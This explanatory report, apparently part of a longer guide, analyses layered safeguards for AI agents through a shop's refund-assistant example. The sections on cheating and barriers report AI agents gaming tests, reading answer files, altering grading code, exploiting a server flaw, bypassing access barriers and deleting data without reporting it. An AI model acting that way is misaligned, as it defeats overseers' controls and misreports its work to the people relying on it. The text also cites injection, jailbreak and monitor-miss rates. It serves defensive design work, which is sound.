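In a June 2026 document, the Frontier Model Forum calls human oversight a core safeguard because people asked to confirm a high-stakes or irreversible action have a chance to catch an error before it spreads. It also warns that people may click through some requests without reading them, creating an "illusion of oversight". Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the attention and skills that oversight requires.

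Both views are compatible with asking people about fewer, more important things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of plans. Some plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than errors, but the higher rate suggests that people engage with a decision when it matters to them. Anthropic has made automatic review the default for many users but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

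IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and letting users add their own limits. A good test for the shop is whether a person can contribute information or judgement that the code lacks.

| Case | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| A $64 refund that meets every rule | Code, with staff checking a random sample later |
| A refund on a stranger's order | Code, which refuses it |
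| A message that may be only a question | The customer, after the assistant asks what they want |
| A $260 refund that the shop may owe | Staff, before payment |
| A photo that may or may not show a crack | Staff, before payment |
| A customer's fifth damage claim this month | Staff, before payment |

The shop shouldn't ask anyone to approve an action it already knows it will never allow. One group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40%.

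The timing of human checks matters in longer tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of 48 people preferred them. For a complaint covering several orders, the assistant could confirm the list of damaged items before calculating any refunds.

IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean reviewers approve everything, or that nearly all proposals are correct. To find out which, the shop can occasionally add a test refund that should be rejected to the queue, with payment disabled, and record whether the reviewer stops it.

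### When nobody answers

A human review queue needs a fallback for nights, holidays and surges. IMDA advises denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable. For the shop, this means an unanswered request stays unpaid, and a time-out must never count as approval.

The customer still needs a reply, so code can send a fixed message confirming that the shop has received the complaint and giving the time by which staff will respond. A fixed reply can't contain an invented refund rule, but it can be false if it promises an answer within a day and the queue is three days long. If the model is unavailable, the shop can offer a web form with fields for the order, item and reason, and process routine refunds without the model.

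### Stopping after repeated errors

A circuit breaker is code that stops an agent or a service after too many failures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. When the automatic check blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason so that the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. If nobody is there to respond, it ends the process.

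The limits must allow for false alarms. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in one test, so an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after roughly 5,000 actions. But false alarms may cluster, because an agent that retries a harmless action can trigger the same mistake again.

The shop needs one breaker for each customer's session and another for the whole refund service. Three refused proposals could end automatic handling for that customer. Repeated errors from the payment service should pause all automatic refunds. After a few minutes, the code can try one waiting refund and resume the rest if it succeeds. Neither breaker helps with errors that no check detects, so an assistant could keep refunding the wrong kettle all day.

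### What a rollback can't undo

To find and repair such errors, the shop needs a log of each customer message, the model version, the proposed call, the result of every check, the approval screen and the final payment. If an update makes the assistant treat late deliveries as damage, staff can search the log for every refund it has proposed since.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the software or data. It works well for a bad prompt or a mistaken change to an order record. But Wang and colleagues note that restoring a system's state may not undo consequences elsewhere. The shop can't unsend an email that promised a customer 60 days to return an item, and it may have to ask a customer to pay back money that has already reached their account.

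Where possible, the shop should delay the irreversible step. If it holds unusual refunds for an hour before sending them to the bank, staff can cancel a mistaken one without contacting the customer, though everyone else in that group waits slightly longer for their refund.

A careless rollback can also cause new losses. If the shop restores yesterday's order database, today's refunds disappear from its records, and the assistant could pay those customers again. Before restarting automatic refunds, the shop has to compare the restored database with the payment service's records and record the missing refunds.

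## How much does each added layer protect?

Every control described so far lets some failures through, so developers combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. The usual argument for it is that miss rates multiply. Suppose code checks each refund the shop's assistant proposes, an LLM judge then reviews it, and each layer misses 10% of improper refunds. If their mistakes are independent, the judge misses 10% of the 10% that got past the code, so 1% get past both.

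More generally, an improper action gets through only if every layer misses it. If *n* layers fail independently and have miss rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, their joint miss rate is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail in only one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the joint failure rate is still 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

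Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate as

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *φ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent. For two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%. The second layer still stops just over half of what the first one misses, but multiplication promised 90%.

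### Holes that line up

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's comparison of a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in *Human error* (2000). Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random and aligning by chance, which is close to the multiplication argument.

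But some of the weaknesses that Reason describes aren't random. Designers, managers or writers of procedures build these "latent conditions" into a system, sometimes years before an accident. Suppose someone at the shop types 60 days instead of 30 in the refund policy, and a developer copies the number into the validator, the system prompt and the judge's instructions. All three layers will then always approve a refund 45 days after delivery.

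In N-version programming, separate programmers write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version on the same input and uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that these versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

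The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Several programmers made the same mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, some tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They also note that they studied only one problem, and that N-version programming can still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts.

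In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Using different languages and agents didn't remove the overlap. Many programs calculated the wrong kind of circle for the same two launch conditions.

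Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program is 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests the multiplication argument on controls for AI agents. The study uses 1,119 proposed actions, including commands that destroy data or expose passwords. Of these, 560 are labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". The study calculates miss rates from the actions labelled "block".

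The stack has one deterministic layer, which compares the text of each action with 174 patterns, and four LLM judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. For almost half of the Opus 5 batches, the provider served Opus 4.8 instead, often without notice. Each layer can return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sends the action to a human.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, and Sonnet missed 17.0%. The table compares how often layers missed the same action with the product of their individual miss rates.

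| Stack | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Haiku and Opus | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 1 (0.2%) | 26 (4.6%) |

Multiplying miss rates gives a good estimate of how often the rule layer and a judge both miss a dangerous action, but a poor one for two judges. Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, or 49%, although it missed only 10.5% of dangerous actions overall. The rule layer missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, which is close to its overall miss rate. Adding Sonnet as a third judge stopped only three more actions.

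### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang turns such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *n* independent layers each missed a share *g* of dangerous actions, their joint miss rate would be *P* = *g*ⁿ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*.

Real layers have different miss rates, so Yang uses their geometric mean for *g*, which is √(*p*₁*p*₂) for two layers. If the layers are independent, *n* then equals the actual number of layers.

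- **Rule layer and Opus:** *g* = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and *P* = 7/560 = 0.0125, so *n* = (−4.38)/(−2.13) ≈ 2.1.
- **Haiku and Opus:** *g* = 0.105 and *P* = 29/560 ≈ 0.052, so *n* = (−2.96)/(−2.25) ≈ 1.3.

The first result is slightly above 2 because the two layers had one fewer miss in common than multiplying their miss rates would predict. By the same measure, the three Claude judges together count as about 1.5 layers.

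The measure can give a pair of layers a high score even when one of them adds no protection. Yang also tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. If it caught nothing that Opus missed, the joint miss rate would be Opus's own 10.5%, but the formula would still give 1.9 layers, because the blocklist's high miss rate raises *g*. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value alongside each result. That minimum is about 1.1 for the rule layer and Opus and 1.0 for Haiku and Opus, so the difference between those pairs is real.

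### Why accuracy doesn't predict what a layer adds

The candidate layer that is most accurate when tested alone is not always the best one to add, as Yang's results show. The three Claude judges together missed 26 dangerous actions, and the next table shows how many of those each candidate would have caught.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Catches among the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 21 |
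| Rule layer | 13.4% | 22 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 10.0% | 22 |
| 50-pattern blocklist | 85.7% | 2 |

The rule layer added slightly more to the stack than GPT-5.5 did, although it missed almost ten times as many actions on its own. The extra rules, written for cloud services, noticeably improved the rule layer's accuracy but added nothing to the stack. Nearly all the additional actions they caught came from one of the study's three test sets, and each of the four judges already caught all of those.

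A new layer protects the shop only when it catches something that the existing layers miss. Its miss rate across all dangerous actions is a poor measure of this, because that rate includes easy cases that another layer has usually stopped already. The shop should test a new layer on improper refunds that got past its current controls. Even if it has only 30 such cases, it will learn more about a second judge from them than from thousands of refunds that the first judge already rejects.

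### Does an escalation count as a catch?

The figures so far count a "review" verdict as a catch, because the action doesn't run straight away. This favours GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the other judges each sent between 2 and 17. When Yang counted "review" verdicts as misses instead, five conclusions changed.

| Result | Escalations count as catches | Escalations count as misses |
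|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, by far the lowest of the judges | 9.8%, close to Opus |
| Correlation of GPT-5.5's misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions GPT-5.5 adds to the Claude judges' catches | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

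Yang calls these five changes reversals, though some only shrink an apparent advantage. All five are unfavourable to GPT-5.5. By contrast, the rule layer rarely escalates, yet it catches 28 of the 32 actions that the Claude judges miss under the stricter count.

GPT-5.5's effective miss rate depends on what human reviewers do with the dangerous actions it escalates. The rate is about 5.6% if they stop half of these actions and close to 9.8% if they approve nearly all of them.

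### Unfamiliar cases and deliberate attacks

The close match between prediction and result for the rule layer and Opus depends on only seven cases that both missed. Yang gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.5 equivalent layers. A separate statistical test did not establish that any rule-and-judge pair was independent, so we can conclude only that the study found no clear correlation.

The rule layer also had an advantage on familiar cases. Its developers had tuned the rules on the first test set and added more when the second revealed gaps. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those sets. In the third set, which covers areas such as cloud services and databases, it missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. Even if its mistakes there were independent of a judge's, it would stop only about half of what the judge missed.

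Results were weaker still on 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team. With warnings and escalations counted as misses, the rule layer missed 431 snippets and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairs that included a rule layer still had less overlap in their misses than pairs of judges, but they were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

The study didn't include attackers deliberately trying to get past both layers. An attacker who finds one action that both layers miss can repeat it, which makes the average joint miss rate of 1.3% a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the strength of a single layer also varied with the type of attack. In their tests of safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules), a guard model let through 3% of attempts from one automated attacker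 and 19% from another.

### Twenty-one judges, fewer than three votes

Other studies confirm that LLM judges share many of their errors. Some of them measure this with an effective number of votes. If *n* judges vote and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. This isn't the same as Yang's number of equivalent layers, because it describes judges who vote together, whereas in a stack any one layer can stop an action.

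*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A team that treated a unanimous verdict as near-certain would have been misled on those items.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge in it. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the formula has an upper limit of 1/*r*, which is 2.8 votes here.

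Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 1.9 independent votes if they came from the same family and 2.9 if they came from different ones. Yang found even less benefit from mixing vendors. An added DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

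This is less surprising given how much different vendors' models have in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share, including training data, ancestry (for example, if both learned from the same older model), training methods and tools. Buying a judge from a second company changes some of these, but both companies have probably trained on much of the same public text. The paper also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

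The judge's errors may also be related to those of the assistant it checks. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the judge misses the assistant's errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. For example, if the shop's judge misses 30% of the assistant's improper refunds but only 10% of the ones staff invented for a test, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would suggest no link. A high ratio isn't proof of a shared blind spot, though, because the invented errors may be easier to spot.

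### Shared blind spots or hard cases?

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 80% of improper refunds are easy to catch and 20% are hard. Two unrelated judges each miss 2% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Within each group, their mistakes are independent.

| Group | Share of improper refunds | Each judge misses | Both judges miss |
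|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 20% | 42% | 17.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.6% |

Multiplying the judges' overall miss rates predicts that both will miss 1% of cases, but they jointly miss 3.6%. If *b* and *t* are two layers' chances of missing a particular case, the joint miss rate is the product of their averages plus the covariance of *b* and *t* across cases. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, and in this example it is 2.6 percentage points. Ghanem credits this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee, who proposed it in the 1980s for independently written programs.

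What the shop should do about joint misses depends on their cause. If two judges share a weakness, such as accepting any message that sounds official, the shop can replace one of them with a different kind of check. But if the customer's message doesn't contain enough information to tell a cracked kettle from an unwanted one, no layer that reads only that message can do so reliably, and the shop would do better to ask for a photo.

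Researchers haven't cleanly separated the two causes. For each pair of judges, Yang scored a case's difficulty by how many of the other layers got it wrong. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the pair's excess overlap, depending on which other layers the score included and how Yang counted escalations. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among most of their jailbreak safeguards, but they tested different safeguards from Yang's and used an adaptive attacker.

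Yang also tested whether the judges shared a blind spot for commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording. Joint misses were less common among disguised commands than among undisguised ones of similar difficulty, the opposite of what a shared blind spot would produce, but the test had very few joint misses. The overlap that difficulty doesn't explain might therefore come from some other shared weakness, or from differences in difficulty that the score didn't capture.

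### Layers that can't see the failure

Multiplication also gives the wrong answer if one of the layers never has a chance to catch the failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated assistant, using invented detection rates and assuming that the layers are independent.

| Layers in place | Direct injections that succeed | Indirect injections that succeed | Unauthorised document requests that succeed |
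|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Model, input filter and output filter | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| All of these, plus access control and a quarantined model | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

The input filter does little against an indirect injection because it checks what the user types, and the attack arrives in a retrieved document. Neither the input filter nor the output filter stops a user from opening someone else's document, since the request and the document can both look normal. Only access control helps with this, because it checks who the user is.

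Refunding a stranger's order is a similar case for the shop. One comparison with the login session can establish who owns the order, which five judges can't do if they read only the customer's message. The shop should therefore count only that comparison as a layer against this failure.

Darapaneni and colleagues add that layers can fail on the same language. If neither the input filter nor the output filter can read Telugu written in Latin letters, both will probably miss an attack in that form. A shop that serves customers in several languages should therefore measure how often both filters miss the same attack in each language. Multiplying the filters' miss rates from English tests could greatly underestimate that figure for other languages.

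### False alarms accumulate

An improper refund has to get past every layer, but a single layer can stop a proper one. If the layers' false alarms are independent and their rates are *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the share of good actions that the stack stops is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ).

If four layers each block 5% of good actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The figure would be 5% if the layers always blocked the same good actions, and 20% if they never blocked the same ones.

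Suppose a shop receives 10 improper and 990 proper refund requests a day. Each layer misses 10% of the improper requests and stops 5% of the proper ones. Assume all errors are independent, which is the best case for catching improper refunds.

| Layers | Improper refunds paid per day | Proper refunds stopped per day | Extra improper refunds stopped by the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 9 |
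| 2 | 0.1 | 97 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 141 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 184 | 0.009 |

The fourth layer prevents about one improper refund every 111 days, but it also stops an additional 42 proper refunds each day. That might make sense if an improper action could destroy the company's database, but not if an improper refund costs the shop $64.

A layer that shares few misses with the others may also share few false alarms, in which case nearly all of its false alarms add to the shop's total. In one part of Yang's data, the rule layer wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four original judges wrongly flagged at most one of those 17.

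Measuring each layer separately can also underestimate how often the full stack wrongly refuses requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the false refusal rates of seven individual safeguards and estimated a total of 60%, but the assembled experimental stack had a rate of 83%. These rates are extreme. The estimate was too low partly because some layers change the prompt, so later layers receive different text from what they received when tested alone.

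Whether a second judge is worth its cost can depend on how often it misses the same errors as the first. The refund judge in the earlier cost calculation misses 20% of wrong proposals and stops 3% of good ones. If 2% of proposals are wrong, about 0.42% of those that pass this judge are still wrong. At $4 per false alarm and one cent per check, a second judge with the same false alarm rate costs about 13 cents per proposal it checks. If it misses 20% of the remaining errors, it prevents about 21 cents in losses per proposal. If it misses 70% of them because it makes similar mistakes to the first judge, it prevents about 8 cents, which is less than it costs to run.

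The second judge has to catch about 48% of what the first one misses to break even. In Yang's tests, Haiku caught 51% of the dangerous actions that Opus missed, while the rule layer caught 88%. The figures may differ for refunds, but a second judge that caught the same share of misses as Haiku would barely break even.

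## Do better models make the layers unnecessary?

The shop's refund judge pays for itself when 2% of proposals are wrong, but not when only 0.1% are. A good enough model would therefore make the judge a waste of money, and the same could be true of other layers. Developers added many of them because earlier models wrote malformed tool calls, forgot instructions and followed instructions in strangers' emails. Newer models do these things less often.

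### The case for removing layers

Newer models do much better on some tests. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every injection without any defence, while 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. Several recent closed models also lose little or no accuracy when they have to answer in JSON, so a team using one has less reason to separate reasoning from formatting.

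The drawbacks of a layer don't shrink as the model improves. Suppose the refund judge's error rates stay the same and the shop handles 1,000 proposals a day. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, the judge stops about 45 a day, of which 16 are real errors. If 0.1% are wrong, it still stops about 31 a day, but on average fewer than one is a real error. Staff would then see nearly 40 false alarms for each real error, and after a few weeks they would probably approve almost anything.

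Layers can also make a capable model less useful. Judging by Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests alone, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would make it complete fewer tasks without measurably improving security. But the attacks in those tests came from a benchmark, and a determined attacker would write new ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that unless an agent is never wrong, its success rate leaves out much of what its operator needs to know. The paper is responding to the most general form of the argument, which it raises as an objection to its own work, that a capable enough model would need no separate measure of reliability. It accepts the objection for an agent that always succeeds, because such an agent is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time.

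### Two assistants that are right 60% of the time

Two refund assistants might each handle 60% of cases correctly. One always succeeds on the same 60% and fails on the rest, so the shop can find out which cases it gets wrong and send those to staff. The other has a 60% chance of success on every case, so the same complaint may lead to a refund today and a refusal tomorrow.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

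*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)².

The predictable assistant scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. If the erratic assistant tries a case five times, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but only an 8% chance of succeeding every time.

Consistency is one of four dimensions in the study, which covers 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The study uses two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, while τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, and in further runs they reworded the instructions, made tools fail or changed the data format.

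| Dimension | What it covers | How newer models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Little improvement in results, and larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, formats change or users word a request differently | Near the maximum for failures and formats; modest gains on rewording, with large differences between models |
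| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success | Confidence is closer to average success; telling successes from failures has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Markedly fewer breaches, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common kind |

Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

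An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to send to staff. In the predictability results on τ-bench, choosing cases by the model's confidence worked about as well as choosing at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. The shop therefore can't yet replace its escalation rules with the model's reported confidence.

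Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a breach and the average severity of a breach, where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe breach in 1%. A shop would need its loss limits much more with the second agent.

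The study gives stronger evidence that success rates are an incomplete measure than it does for keeping any particular layer. It used one agent design per benchmark and didn't test whether adding controls improved the scores. It also kept only 26 τ-bench tasks after dropping those with known errors, and used GPT-4o, an old model, to judge the breaches.

Rabanser and colleagues also expect models to stay well short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. That reason doesn't apply to the shop, whose refunds will be about as difficult next year as they are now. If a model handles each routine refund correctly 99.9% of the time, its outcome consistency is 0.996, and the difference between accuracy and consistency hardly matters. The objection is therefore stronger for a narrow, stable task than for an open-ended one.

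### Success by cheating

Cheating can also inflate an agent's success rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary conditions the models passed on 41.5% of attempts, but solved the task honestly on only 26.1%. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching the internet for a published answer or reading the answer file. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. With that prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often than without it.

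The best models now cheat far less than others on some tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 20 models, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

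New models don't necessarily have low cheating rates. Two Google models from November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A team that removes a layer because "models have improved" could easily be using a model that hasn't improved enough.

A low cheating rate on one set of tasks may not hold on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that grades the work. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not lower task success, which is a good argument for layers of this kind.

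Deliberate attacks remain a problem for even the most resistant models. In a November 2026 contest run by Gray Swan, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 of them for a 50% chance of breaking the most resistant model. A script could make that many in an afternoon, unless the shop limits attempts.

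### What capable models do at a barrier

A more capable model may also be better at finding a way around a control. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work, some of them on US government websites:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
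- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

In three of the four cases, Claude bypassed a barrier or exploited a weak point instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened. The report therefore shows that a leading model sometimes behaves like this, but not how often.

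Anthropic makes some of the most capable models and can retrain them, but it still chose to rely on a barrier outside the model. In response to these cases, it cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The monitoring had blocked every case in the report, but it may still miss new ones.

If the shop's assistant has a $260 refund rejected, it might offer a goodwill credit instead, so the limit has to cover everything it can pay on an order.

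The agent's own account of such an action may not help an investigator. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in records of cybersecurity tests, and found that all five models tested had cheated. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An investigator therefore needs a log written by code.

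The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reports AISI's warning that the harm from cheating could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays the same. Companies may increase the harm further by giving better models more authority. If 2% of refunds are wrong and each wrong refund costs $64, the average loss is $1.28 per refund. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong but the shop lets it approve payments of $5,000, the average loss rises to $5 per payment. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies demand more reliability from agents with more autonomy.

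### Which layers can go?

Some layers make up for a model's mistakes and become less necessary as those mistakes become rarer. Others supply facts the model doesn't have, or limit the damage when something else goes wrong.

| Control | What a better model changes | What the shop still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retries for malformed calls | Fewer calls need repair | The schema check, which costs almost nothing |
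| Long prompts with many examples | The model needs fewer reminders | The shop's own rules, such as the 30-day limit |
| LLM judge for routine refunds | The judge finds fewer real errors | Staff checks on a random sample |
| Check on who owns the order | Nothing, because the answer is in the login session and the order database | The whole check |
| Limits on each refund and on the daily total | The shop may choose higher limits | A limit of some size |
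| Idempotency key | Nothing, because the fault is in the connection to the payment service | The key |
| Log written by code | Fewer entries record mistakes | The log |

Even a very capable model can't know who has logged in unless its input includes that information. The shop could put the customer's number and the order's owner in the prompt and let the model compare them. The models in SudoBench refused most unauthorised requests when they had such information, and a better model might refuse nearly all of them. But code would still have to fetch both facts, and it could compare them in one more line, without the chance of error that a model would add.

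Limits on loss also take little effort to set up, and they protect the shop if its opinion of the model is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the assistant's credentials had not allowed deletion, it could not have deleted the database, however badly it followed instructions. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted program.

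### Evidence for removing a layer

The shop can use its existing records to check whether the judge is still useful. Staff look at every refund the judge stops, so they can note which ones were really wrong. At 1,000 proposals a day, the judge has to stop about two real errors a day, or 60 a month, to cover its costs. If a better model means the judge now stops only 24 real errors a month, the shop has a good reason to remove it.

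The count should leave out errors that a later check would have caught. It may also be too low, because tired staff can mistake a real error for another false alarm, so someone should recheck a sample carefully. Accurate labels matter a great deal when errors are this rare. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors, and agents looked better calibrated once Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, because some confident answers marked as failures had been correct.

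A month without incidents is weak evidence about the risk of attacks, because the judge may have deterred attackers. Before removing it, the shop should have testers try to get improper refunds past the remaining controls. The testers should repeat and reword their requests, since a model that refuses a request once may grant it the next time.

This kind of record can't justify removing a limit on losses. To be 95% confident that a $50,000 mistake happens less than once in 100,000 actions, the shop would need about 300,000 actions without such a mistake. A limit in the payment code takes almost no effort to keep, so there is little reason to test whether the shop can do without it.

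The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues consider a reliability claim valid only for the failure, conditions and system tested, and call for new tests when the model, prompt or tools change. If the shop removes the judge, it can keep the code and still run it on a sample of refunds after each model update, logging its verdicts without blocking payments. A sudden rise in real errors would be a reason to restore the judge.

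## How is a full set of controls chosen and tested for one application?

The shop needs to know what each layer adds to the others, both when it first picks its controls and when it decides whether to keep a layer. Published catalogues list candidates, but the shop can't tell from them which ones suit its refund assistant.

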